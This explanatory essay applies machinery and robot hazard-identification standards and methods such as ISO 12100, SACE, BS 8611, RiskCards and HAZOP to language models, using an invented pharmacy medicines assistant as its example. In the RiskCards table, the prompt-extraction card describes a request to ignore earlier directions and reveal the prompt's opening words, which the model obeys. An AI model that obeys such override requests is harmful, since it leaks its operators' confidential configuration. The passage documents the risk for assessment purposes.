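# Hazard identification for language models: what safety engineering for robots and autonomous systems can and cannot assess

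## How safety engineers assess machines and robots

In hazard identification, safety engineers look for the ways a product could hurt someone. For machines, this is part of a fixed procedure. Engineers describe how people will use the machine, list what could injure them, estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be, decide whether that risk is acceptable, and change the machine if it isn't. The international standard ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), gives the general version of this procedure. Since the early 2020s, some safety engineers have proposed applying a similar procedure to language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants.

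ISO 12100 is a general standard, supplemented by narrower ones that cover either a single safeguard or danger, such as noise, or one kind of machine. A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence where it differs from ISO 12100. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still in force, but ISO is preparing a replacement that deals with artificial intelligence. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is the October 2025 draft of the replacement, and *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, is a third draft, dated July 2026.

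### From hazard to harm

Suppose a robot arm picks hot metal bolts out of a furnace and drops them into a tray. ISO defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and this arm has at least two: moving metal, which can crush, and the hot bolt, which can burn. Neither hurts anyone while people stay away. A technician who reaches in to free a jammed bolt is in a hazardous situation, meaning a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. If the arm then restarts without warning and breaks the technician's wrist, the restart is a hazardous event and the broken wrist is the harm. ISO counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, although other fields of safety engineering also include damage to property, the environment and domestic animals.

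Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers assess it for each of these chains rather than for the arm as a whole. The hot bolt is the same hazard in every factory, but the risk of a burn is much higher where technicians clear jams by hand every hour than where they do it once a year with the furnace cold.

ISO assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures, so an engineer who finds one does not need to wait for an accident before acting. In the 2025 draft, ISO also warns against treating few or no accidents as a sign of low risk.

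Engineers who use STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a method for finding danger in how the parts of a system control one another, define a hazard differently, as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An ISO analysis of the arm would list "hot bolt" and "moving arm" as hazards, while an STPA analysis would list something like "the arm moves while a person is inside its workspace". The STPA hazard already includes the person and the exposure, so it is closer to what ISO calls a hazardous situation. The difference matters in practice because the factory cannot get rid of hot bolts, which are its product, but it can try to keep the system out of the dangerous state.

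### The loop

The designer begins by setting the limits of the machine, including its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines such misuse as use the designer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For the arm, the limits cover who will operate it, how far it reaches and how long its parts last. They also cover a technician reaching in without stopping the arm because the shift is behind schedule. The ISO draft lists carelessness, the "path of least resistance" and pressure to keep the machine running as examples of what can lead to misuse.

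Within those limits, the designer looks for hazards and the situations that expose people to them. The search covers the machine's whole life, from transport and installation to scrapping, and every task that people perform on it, including cleaning, fault-finding and recovery from a jam. It also covers both normal operation and malfunctions. If the designer misses a hazard at this stage, nobody will estimate or reduce its risk in the later steps.

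The designer next estimates the risk of each hazardous situation by judging how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether someone could avoid or limit the harm. For the arm, the designer asks how often technicians reach in, how often the arm restarts by itself, and whether a technician would see it coming and pull back in time. ISO acknowledges that only a qualitative estimate is possible in many applications, and it prefers that engineers put their effort into reducing risks rather than measuring them exactly.

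The designer then decides from the estimate whether the risk needs reducing. This is partly a social judgement, because ISO's draft ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society", with legal requirements as the minimum.

If the risk is too high, the designer removes the hazard or reduces the risk, preferably through a safer design, then with guards, and lastly with warnings. The designer then repeats the procedure, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. For example, a fence around the arm keeps visitors out but can trap a technician inside, so the designer adds that hazard to the list. The goal is to reduce risk as far as practicable, and the designer must prioritize safety, the machine's function, ease of use and cost, in that order. The risk that remains after the protective measures is called the residual risk.

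### What the robot and road-vehicle standards add

An industrial robot arm leaves its manufacturer with no gripper, task or surroundings, so ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, treats it as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) covers the robot application, which is the arm together with its gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment. Most of the hazards arise at this level. ISO considers a complete list of significant hazards impossible because robot applications vary so much, and points out that even applications of the same kind can carry different risks. For example, a robot may handle a small hot metal bolt or a large, harmless box of paper tissues. ISO also avoids the popular term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be shown to be safe for work alongside people.

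ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that keep the public away from the robot and admit only working adults. For robots used around other people, the standard is ISO 13482. Its current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry a person. It allows for users of any age or capability and for physical contact between person and robot. ISO confirmed that edition in 2020. By June 2026 its successor, ISO's *Robotics*, had reached the final-draft stage, with a wider scope that includes service robots for personal and commercial use.

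Two standards for road vehicles cover harm from different causes. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that stops sending data. Its current edition dates from 2018, and ISO's *Road vehicles*, a working draft of Part 7, belongs to a planned third edition. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that occurs without such a fault. For example, a camera and its software may work exactly as designed and still mistake a pale lorry against a bright sky for open road. A language model's wrong answer is usually more like the camera's mistake than the sensor's failure, because every component has worked as designed.

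### Safety, security and two kinds of failure

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) criticized people who work on AI for blurring several distinctions these methods depend on. One is between safety and security. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to protect the system from its surroundings, often from a deliberate attacker. A robot arm that strikes a technician is a safety problem, and an intruder in the arm's controller is a security problem. Both problems occur if the intruder raises the arm's speed limit and the arm then hits someone. Under ISO's draft, a security breach creates no new hazard but can set off a hazardous event.

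The distinction affects the choice of method. Security teams score vulnerabilities, but those scores are little help in judging the harm a product does in ordinary use, when no one is attacking it. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the term "red teaming". In security it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful output, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to what engineers call boundary or stress testing.

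Khlaaf also distinguishes random from systematic failure. A bearing in the robot arm wears out unpredictably, but engineers can measure the average time between failures across thousands of bearings and plan around it. Software doesn't wear out. If two parts of a program sometimes write to the same piece of memory at the wrong moment, every copy has the defect and will fail under the same conditions. This failure is systematic, and only a change to the design, the documentation or some similar factor removes it. Engineers of critical software therefore rely less on failure rates and more on rigorous development, with stricter requirements when more depends on the program. ISO draws the same line in the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, whose definition of "failure" excludes items consisting only of software. The 2025 draft has a broader definition without that exclusion.

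A language model's tendency to give bad answers comes from how developers built and trained it, and every copy has that tendency, even though the same question may get a good answer on one occasion and a bad one on the next. A tester can count the bad answers much as an engineer counts worn bearings, but the count holds only for the questions in the test. Customers who phrase things differently or ask about other matters may get bad answers at a quite different rate.

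### The model and the deployment

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of answer. No programmer writes a rule for each reply. When the model runs, it usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so its answers vary.

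People always use a language model as part of a larger system, called the deployment. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a model into its app to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chain writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the chain's product leaflets, adds a filter for dangerous requests and arranges for pharmacists to take over some conversations. The deployment includes the model and all these additions, along with the interface, the staff and the customers. The same model might also draft sales emails for a furniture shop, where a wrong number might lose a customer a discount rather than damage their kidneys.

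ISO drew up its division between the robot and the robot application for machinery, but it also fits language models well. The model corresponds to the partly completed product, and many of its hazards become definite only once somebody gives it a job. Research on automated cars supports this conclusion. In their survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that validating a general-purpose model before adapting it to a task is not enough. Fine-tuning, or additional training, changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour, so the earlier evidence no longer holds. A pharmacy chain that fine-tunes its model has to test the finished assistant, even if the developer tested the original model.

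### Why engineers proposed the transfer, and what strains it

Khlaaf begins the case for borrowing from safety engineering by noting that AI developers had already adopted individual techniques and much of the vocabulary, but not the procedure that makes them useful. Researchers had also drawn up long lists of harms that models might cause. The pharmacy chain cannot work out from such a list which harms could arise in its app, how they would arise, how probable they are, or how to look for harms the list leaves out.

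Khlaaf also objected to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. In Khlaaf's view, alignment is a kind of requirement for what the system should do, whereas safety analysis examines what harm could follow even when the system meets that requirement. An assistant that answers every question promptly and kindly, as the chain wished, might keep a customer with chest pain typing when they should be calling an ambulance. An alignment researcher could fairly reply that a system with properly human values would have sent that customer to hospital. Khlaaf's answer is that even a well-meant specification leaves a need to look for hazards, because complex systems that meet such specifications still cause harm in ways their designers did not foresee.

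Safety engineers' methods transfer fairly directly to language models that control physical robots. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built a checkpoint between a person's spoken or written command and the robot. They defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, a definition they credit to ISO 12100, though the 2010 edition has no entry for the word, and they adopted the chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what the system knows about the user. Fixed rules then authorise the command, reject it or hold it back, in many cases to ask the user for missing information. On 230 test commands, the checkpoint let through fewer defective ones than existing systems did and still accepted most harmless ones. This system still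 controls an arm moving through a room, much as in a factory. The pharmacy's app moves nothing, and three features of language models make the old procedure harder to apply.

Language models have open-ended uses. The designer of the robot arm can list what it handles and who comes near it, but a customer can type anything into the medicines assistant. Khlaaf considers the risk of a general-purpose model intractable to assess until someone defines the conditions of its use, and notes that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, a description of the conditions under which a system should work properly. This would give the analyst defined conditions to assess, but customers could still ask about things outside them.

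A language model's behaviour is also learned rather than specified. Engineers gain confidence in critical software by inspecting the code, proving properties of it and testing it against a specification. According to Khlaaf, a language model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Nobody can read the weights and find a rule that governs advice on children's doses. ISO's draft partly accounts for AI, listing "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the reasons a machine may malfunction and the type of training data among the limits to consider. But the medicines assistant could give dangerous advice without evolving, by repeating a pattern it learned in training.

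Finally, a language model's harm depends on what people believe and do. ISO defines a hazard zone as a space in or around a machine, and a technician can often see a robot arm swing and step back. A customer who reads a model's false claim that ibuprofen and naproxen are safe to take together sees only a confident sentence. Any injury happens hours or weeks later, somewhere else, after the customer has believed the claim, ignored the leaflet and taken both drugs. Its probability depends as much on the customer's trust and knowledge as on the model, and the customer may meanwhile have passed the advice on to a neighbour. Other effects are not physical. If customers gradually stop asking pharmacists questions, something of value may be lost, but an engineer who kept to ISO 12100's definition of harm as "physical injury or damage to health" would have no reason to record it. The British robot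 standard BS 8611 uses the broader concept of ethical hazard, which also covers psychological, social and environmental harm.

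## Setting the limits of use

A designer who follows ISO 12100 writes down a machine's limits before looking for hazards. The standard has four groups of limits, one of which is use limits. To set these, the designer starts with the intended use, which means use in accordance with the instructions. The designer then considers the users' age, strength, sight, hearing and dominant hand, and whether they are trained operators, apprentices or members of the public. The designer also considers bystanders. The operator of a neighbouring machine probably understands the danger, office staff may know only the site's safety rules, and a visiting child may know neither.

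Space limits cover how far the machine moves and how much room people need to run and repair it. Time limits cover the life of the machine and of the parts that wear out. Other limits cover anything else relevant, such as the material the machine processes, how clean the machine has to be and whether it can withstand rain.

The use limits include foreseeable misuse. ISO lists carelessness, shortcuts, production pressure, losing control of the machine, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, and the behaviour of particular groups such as children. The limits define what the designer analyses, including the predictable ways people will exceed them. ISO's flowchart also allows the designer to go back and revise the limits, for example by restricting a robot arm to cold bolts when no guard makes hot ones safe enough.

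A designer can enter almost nothing under these headings for a general-purpose language model. Its developer offers it for whatever people type, and anyone who can write can use it. It has no reach of its own, because people can take its text anywhere. Its weights don't wear out, although the facts it learned go out of date. Describing its use as "answers questions in text" would exclude very little.

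Without limits of use, the list of hazards has no natural end. A wrong number in a model's answer could lead to an overdose, a missed court deadline or an overloaded shelf. Severity and probability differ in each case, so "wrong number" is too vague to estimate as a single hazard, but an analyst who listed it separately for every possible use would never finish.

### Khlaaf's five categories

The operational design domain (ODD), which Khlaaf borrowed from automated driving, is meant to solve this problem. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, so engineers assess it for the first set of conditions and make no claim about the others. Road types and weather are mostly irrelevant to a language model, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories.

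The first limit is the application, such as human health, law or journalism. The second is users and agents, which includes the people who type the questions, the people whom the output concerns, the people whose data went into the model, and any human who supervises it. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for this supervisor, because developers often mention a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. For instance, a pharmacist who corrects the medicines assistant's answers has a different job from one who is named so that somebody is accountable.

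The third category, the vector, is the part of the system through which harm arises or spreads, such as the training data, the model, the interface or the monitoring arrangements. Protected characteristics, including age, disability, language and pregnancy, are a separate category because Khlaaf judges that most harms found so far fall disproportionately on protected groups. The last category, assets, covers what the organisation could lose, such as data, computing power and money.

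Khlaaf's template for recording hazards has a column for each category. One sample entry concerns a program that classifies skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data underrepresents some groups, and the trigger is someone using the program on non-white skin. The entry also lists human health as the application, the end user as the agent, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. The potential effect is that the program misses a cancer or calls it benign.

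Khlaaf requires a separate assessment for each intended use, even when several uses share the same risk, because the risk's source and consequences can differ. Aviation authorities approve individual designs without waiting for a way to certify every conceivable vehicle, and Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first.

Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 applications, 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. Taking one entry from each list gives 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations to consider. Fixing the application reduces this to 6,384. That is still a large number, but many of these combinations will be empty or trivial, and a team can group others.

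The categories describe who could be harmed, and how, more fully than they describe the conditions in which the system should work. An analyst could use them without recording which questions the assistant should answer or when a pharmacist is on duty. However, Khlaaf invites organisations to add their own categories.

### York's operating context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers systems that make decisions without direct human control, such as self-driving cars and delivery robots. Under the guidance, developers begin by stating what the system does by itself and what it leaves to people. In one example, an office delivery robot finds its own way around but relies on a person to load the packages.

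The developers then describe the operational domain, a more general name for the ODD, and the scenarios that can arise within it. In one scenario, the robot and an office worker approach the same corner from opposite directions. Developers must have experienced people review both the domain and the scenarios, and must also check the scenarios using simulation or data from systems already in use. They then argue, with evidence, that their description of the operating context is complete and correct enough to support safe operation.

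Choosing the level of detail is difficult at this stage. A description of the office that lists only "walls" misses that some sensors can't detect translucent ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues would replace "people" with separate entries for adults and children. But each distinction multiplies the combinations, and too many combinations make the analysis unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street. Developers can only try to leave few scenarios unidentified and design the system to cope with unexpected ones.

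SACE also has a later stage that covers what happens when the system leaves its domain, which Khlaaf's template lacks. Khlaaf's categories prompt an analyst to consider discrimination and the people behind the training data, whereas SACE leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance. The pharmacy chain could reasonably use both.

### The medicines assistant

The pharmacy chain is invented, and so are all the figures about it. Its medicines assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The chain's safety team writes its limits under ISO's four headings:

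| Limit | Medicines assistant |
|---|---|
| Use | Answers adults' questions about medicines that the chain sells without a prescription: what they are for, how to take them and what not to combine them with. Gives no diagnoses, no doses for children under 12 and no advice on changing a prescribed treatment. Users have no medical training, and some are pregnant, elderly, ill or frightened. |
| Space | Works only in the chain's app. Can search the chain's leaflets and stock list. Cannot open medical records, search the web or place orders. |
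| Time | The assessment lasts six months and covers one version of the model. A new version means a new assessment. Pharmacists can take over conversations between 8 am and 10 pm. |
| Other | Text in English only, with no photographs. |

The team lists customers who are pregnant or have kidney disease separately from other adults, just as the shuttle bus needs separate entries for children. A painkiller that suits most adults may be dangerous for these customers.

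The team then writes down three foreseeable misuses, none of them intended to cause harm. A parent with a feverish four-year-old asks for a child's dose late at night and, when the assistant declines, asks for the adult dose and halves it, which is the easiest course when the shops are shut. Someone who has swallowed too many paracetamol tablets asks the assistant what to do instead of calling for emergency help, which resembles the reflex reactions on ISO's list. A shop worker with a long queue types customers' questions about their prescriptions into the app and reads out the answers as if a pharmacist had given them. Even if only one conversation in 10,000 involves a given misuse, the chain will see about 100 cases of it a month.

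### When declared limits fail

All three people ignore limits that the chain has published. For machinery, ISO includes foreseeable misuse in the analysis because users may not follow instructions. But a robot arm's construction restricts the ways people can misuse it. A language model produces a fluent reply to almost any request, so the range of foreseeable misuse can be nearly as wide as the range of things people ask about. Khlaaf's template has no separate column for misuse, although an analyst could enter it as a trigger. An analyst who declares a narrow ODD and then adds misuse honestly may end up with much of the long list that the ODD was supposed to shorten.

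Tools create another problem because they can change a language model's limits without changing the model. A robot arm's reach depends on its length, but a language model's reach depends on the tools it can call, such as search engines, databases and other programs. If the chain added web search, the assistant might answer from a stranger's forum post instead of the leaflet. If the assistant could place orders, it might order tablets that it had wrongly recommended. A model that can write and run code can extend its reach further by building a tool that nobody at the chain supplied or assessed. Hawkins and colleagues allow for a domain whose boundary shifts during operation, but they expect a system to spend little time outside its domain. For a model with tools, changes of reach can be part of normal work.

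Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, raise the most basic objection, which is that nobody can list in advance everything a household robot may be told to do in ordinary language. Traditional hazard analysis starts from a finite list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and looks for the risks of each. A robot that accepts any instruction has what they call an "effectively infinite functional space", because each new command can create a new function. An ODD doesn't remove this problem, because even if it restricts the robot to one kitchen, people can still ask for countless things there.

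They respond by generating hazards from the instructions. Given a command to deliver hot soup while a child is playing, their program picks out elements such as "child" and "delivery" and looks up physical attributes for each in rules written by experts. Children move suddenly, for instance, and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then works out how one, two or three of these elements could interact. Besides the risk of a collision, an emergency stop to avoid the child could throw the soup over them. The program turns that hazard into a requirement that the robot brake gently when it carries something hot.

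Chen and colleagues produced 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting scenarios. Human raters and a language model judge both preferred the results to those of two simpler prompting methods. The experiment shows that software can find hazards that a fixed list of functions would leave out. It cannot show how many hazards remain, because the researchers chose the starting scenarios and the experts' rules cover only what the experts thought of. The pharmacy chain could build similar rules from known drug interactions and medical conditions, but they would not help when a customer asks about something else.

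### Enforcing limits in the deployment

The chain does not have to rely on customers to respect the limits in the ODD. Machines often have what ISO calls a limiting device, which stops them from exceeding a designed limit on, say, pressure or movement. The chain can build equivalents around the model even though the model has no limits of its own, but this works better for some limits than for others.

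Limits of use work best when they apply to tools, data and places. If the chain never connects the assistant to its ordering system or to medical records, the assistant can't place orders or read those records, whatever a customer types. Ordinary software enforces these limits, and engineers can inspect and test it with their usual methods. Supplying few tools, and reassessing the deployment before adding another, is therefore a straightforward remedy for some of the problems with tools.

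Limits on topics and people are harder to enforce, because something has to recognise when a conversation has crossed them. SACE treats this as a separate problem. A system may recognise the boundary too late, miss it, detect one that isn't there, or switch rapidly back and forth. Often it can't sense the relevant condition directly and needs a proxy, as when a car estimates how hard it is raining from the speed of its wipers. Hawkins and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, so that a drone with a wind limit of 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as the boundary.

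The assistant can't see who is typing, so the chain has to rely on customers' words. Suppose that 2% of conversations, or 20,000 a month, concern a child under 12, and that a filter catches 95% of them and misses the other 1,000. If the filter also wrongly stops 1% of the remaining 980,000 conversations, it interrupts 9,800 of them, and about a third of its alarms are false. A wider margin, such as stopping every conversation that mentions a child, would catch more of the dangerous cases but also interrupt more harmless ones.

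Those interruptions create their own risk because, as ISO warns, people have an incentive to get around a protective measure that slows them down or is difficult to use. The filter can be easier to get around than a machine guard, which may take a spanner to remove, because a parent only has to leave out the word "child".

The chain also has to decide what the assistant does when it recognises that it is outside its domain. SACE calls for a minimum risk strategy, which might mean returning to the domain, handing over to a person or falling back on a few basic protective behaviours. A polite refusal could delay urgent help for a customer who has taken too much paracetamol. Showing the emergency number at once and passing the conversation to a pharmacist would be better. No pharmacist is available at 2 am, however, and Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to plan for this kind of failure.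 The chain can either extend the pharmacists' hours or revise its limits so that the assistant closes at night.

Enforcement turns the operational design domain (ODD) from a statement of intended use into an actual limit on use, at least for a deployment. It does little to limit the use of a model sold on its own, because the developer doesn't control the filters, tools and staff that another company will put around it.

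### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. The Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is close to ISO's, but also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

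The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A regulator can therefore deal with a model before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules on models became enforceable in August 2026. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

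A chatbot that its provider offers for every purpose is also a system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would stop the provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by naming no particular purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including them. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and warns that it may set a high bar for providers who advertise their products for recruitment or legal research. The guidelines are not binding. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis of the draft, EPD expected the Commission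 to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Under the draft guidelines, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk may also take on the obligations of a provider. If the pharmacy chain bought a general-purpose assistant to answer questions about medicines and its personnel department then used it to screen job applicants, the chain could take on those obligations without having altered the model.

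## Finding hazards with lists, guide words and failure modes

Once a designer has set a product's limits, the next step is to find the hazards within them. Several methods do this by working through a list. A checklist contains hazards that others have already found. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words, such as "more" and "late", to each function of the product. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the product's parts, or the steps of a process, and asks how each one could fail.

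### Checklists for robots

BSI published BS 8611, its guide to the ethical hazards of robots, in 2016 and replaced it with *BS 8611:2023* (2023). According to *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020), the first edition defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and the first edition lists 20 of them in four categories. The table below gives examples from the description of the standard in *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots, and pairs each with a counterpart for the pharmacy chain's medicines assistant.

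| Category | Examples from the 2016 edition | Possible counterpart in the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Deception, loss of trust, robot addiction, loss of privacy, treating a robot as if it were human | A customer believes that a pharmacist is typing the answers |
| Application | Misuse, dehumanisation, a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human | The assistant accepts a parent's claim to be asking about an adult |
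| Commercial and financial | Unequal access, lack of informed consent, unclear legal responsibility | Customers who read little English get worse help |
| Environmental | Effects of the robot itself and of its operation | Data centres use electricity and water to run the model |

For each hazard, BSI also describes the resulting risk, ways to reduce it and ways to check that those measures work. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade article on the first edition, includes the entry for a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human, where the risk is malign or inadequate human control. BSI's remedy is to give the robot a model of appropriate control and have it reach a safe state, which developers check with software verification and expert guidance. The medicines assistant needs something similar, because it can't confirm that a customer who claims to be a nurse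 is one.

BSI wrote this list for robots, not chatbots. According to the trade article, the foreword to the 2016 edition acknowledges that it does not address "non-embodied autonomous systems", and BSI describes the 2023 edition, too, as guidance for robots. Much of the list still applies to chatbots. Deception, addiction and loss of privacy can occur without a body because they depend on what people believe about a system and what they tell it. Other hazards take a different form. For example, a robot's environmental effects include those of its materials and disposal, whereas the assistant's come mainly from the computers that run it. Hazards from a robot's size or movement mostly don't apply.

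BSI also proposes, as a general test, that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human operator performing the same action. For the medicines assistant, the natural comparison is with a pharmacist at the counter, who can see that a customer is pregnant, confused or in pain. At 2 am the comparison is less clear, because the customer's alternative may be a leaflet or a search engine.

Winfield and Winkle tried out ethical risk assessment on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras, an internet connection and a chatbot. They listed 13 hazards, rated the risk of each as high, medium or low, and proposed a remedy for each. Several of the hazards came from the bear's conversation, so they would also apply to a chatbot without a robot body. For example, a child might believe that RoboTed had feelings for her. The remedy was to design the chatbot to avoid phrases such as "I like you".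 RoboTed also let parents watch, listen and speak through it remotely. Winfield and Winkle thought parents might come to rely on this as childcare, and considered the risk serious enough to suggest removing the function.

At least five of the 13 hazards in the exercise were missing from the BS 8611 checklist, including weak security and the lack of data logs for investigating an accident. The ratings were also hard to justify, because researchers have no agreed measure of hazards such as excessive trust. Winfield and Winkle therefore advise design teams to consult a wide range of potential users, with help from psychologists or social scientists, instead of relying on their own judgement.

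In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues later assessed a real toy called Purrble, a plush animal that children soothe when they are upset. Purrble has no language, network connection or data collection, so many of RoboTed's hazards did not apply. However, its fur was not washable, and siblings or classmates were likely to share it, which created a hygiene risk. To find this risk, the researchers had to think about how children would use this particular toy, since a general list of ethical hazards would hardly have led them to it.

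### Risk cards for language models

In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a checklist specifically for language models. They considered general classifications of harm too broad for assessing one product, and documentation of a single model too narrow, because many models share the same risks. Their checklist is a set of RiskCards, each of which describes one risk in a standard format. Anyone can reuse, edit or add cards, and an assessor selects those relevant to a particular deployment.

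The table shows the fields of a card and two examples, one that Derczynski and colleagues published and an invented one that the pharmacy chain might write.

| Field | Published card | Pharmacy chain's card |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Prompt extraction | False reassurance about combining medicines |
| Description | A model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration | A model tells someone that two medicines are safe together when they are not |
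| Categories of harm | Loss of privacy through inference; information harms | Material harm from false information; diminished health |
| Who is harmed and how | Developer: social and financial harm. Provider: legal harm | Reader: physical harm. Developer: legal harm |
| Evidence of harm | A publication and a social media post | Medical reports on people who took both medicines |
| Actions required for harm | An outsider extracts the information, recognises what it is and acts on it | The reader believes the answer, has both medicines and takes them |
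| Sample prompt and output | A request to ignore earlier directions and return the first 50 words of the prompt, which the model does | A question about taking ibuprofen with naproxen, which the model wrongly answers with "yes" |
| Notes | None | More dangerous for people with kidney disease or stomach ulcers |

The "actions required" field is especially useful because it covers the steps between a hazard and a harm. The retail chain can look for a protective measure at each step, such as a link to the leaflet beside the answer or a warning at the till when someone buys both medicines.

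Derczynski and colleagues distinguish five groups in the field for who is harmed: the model's provider, developers, people who read the text, people who publish it, and outsiders whom the text describes, who may not know it exists. The kinds of harm also extend well beyond those in ISO 12100. Illegal output and unfair stereotypes have their own categories, while damage to health, which is central to that standard, is one entry in a category that also includes loss of privacy.

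An assessor first describes the deployment and then selects the relevant cards. The pharmacy chain could leave out prompt extraction if the assistant's standing instructions contained nothing confidential. The assessor then chooses testers with suitable knowledge, preferably from outside the organisation that provides the model, because a provider that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. For each card, the testers try to make the model produce the harmful output by rephrasing the sample prompt, repeating it and placing it in different settings, such as a poem or a data file. They record both successful and unsuccessful attempts.

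Derczynski and colleagues recommend doing this by hand. Automatic classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text, work best in widely used languages, and go out of date as language changes. Some marked "toot" as profane, which people noticed when they applied them to Mastodon, a social network. Derczynski and colleagues also think that testers who see only a score stop learning how the model fails. Automatic graders have probably improved since 2023, but this last concern doesn't depend on their accuracy. But a few testers working by hand can examine only a tiny share of the assistant's million conversations a month, so the chain would probably want to use automatic graders as well.

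### Guide words

HAZOP is meant to lead a team to new hazards, beyond those already described in a checklist. The method comes from chemical plants, where a team might consider a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor. The team states the intended flow and then applies the guide words. "No" flow could mean a failed pump, "less" flow could mean a partial blockage, and "reverse" flow could mean chemicals are running back up the pipe. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. A facilitator takes the team through every guide word for every section of the plant. Some combinations make no sense, but going through them all makes people consider possibilities that nobody would otherwise have raised.

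In *X-HAZOP* (2025), Menon, Rainer and colleagues described a family of HAZOP-based methods for finding the ethical hazards of assistive robots, which help people in daily life. The main one is ethical HAZOP (EHAZOP), which they first proposed in 2024. It has eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply them to what the robot does, how it looks and how much it does without human control. Each combination leads to a "what if?" question, such as "What if the robot acts earlier than the user expects?"

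In a chemical plant, the guide word "less" means less than the designers intended, whereas in EHAZOP it means less than the user expects. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) look for hazards where a system's behaviour differs from what people expect, so a robot can be hazardous even when it works as designed. This makes the method suitable for language models, because customers have expectations of them even though nobody has specified the right answer to every question. According to the project's website, Stories and Computing, EHAZOP can be applied to disembodied AI.

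Menon and colleagues held two EHAZOP workshops. In the first, five university researchers, with backgrounds ranging from architecture to robotics, examined a humanoid robot called ARI in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. In the second, 13 students aged 13 to 17 examined a smaller humanoid robot, Pepper, at their school. Both groups considered the same three functions: reminding the user to take medication, offering to call a relative when the robot detects that the user is lonely, and suggesting stretching exercises when the user hasn't moved for some time.

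The two groups' results fill 16 rows of a table, and some rows describe different forms of the same hazard. One row covers the risk that the medication reminder could lead users to trust the robot with wider medical tasks. Three of the hazards were missing from BS 8611. The first was erosion of confidence, in which users begin to doubt their own feelings because the robot repeatedly suggests that they are lonely. The second was cultural flattening, in which users come to think they ought to share the values behind the robot's prompts and lose touch with their own culture. The third was a change in how users think about company, because the robot offers it as a cure for something bad instead of a pleasure in itself.

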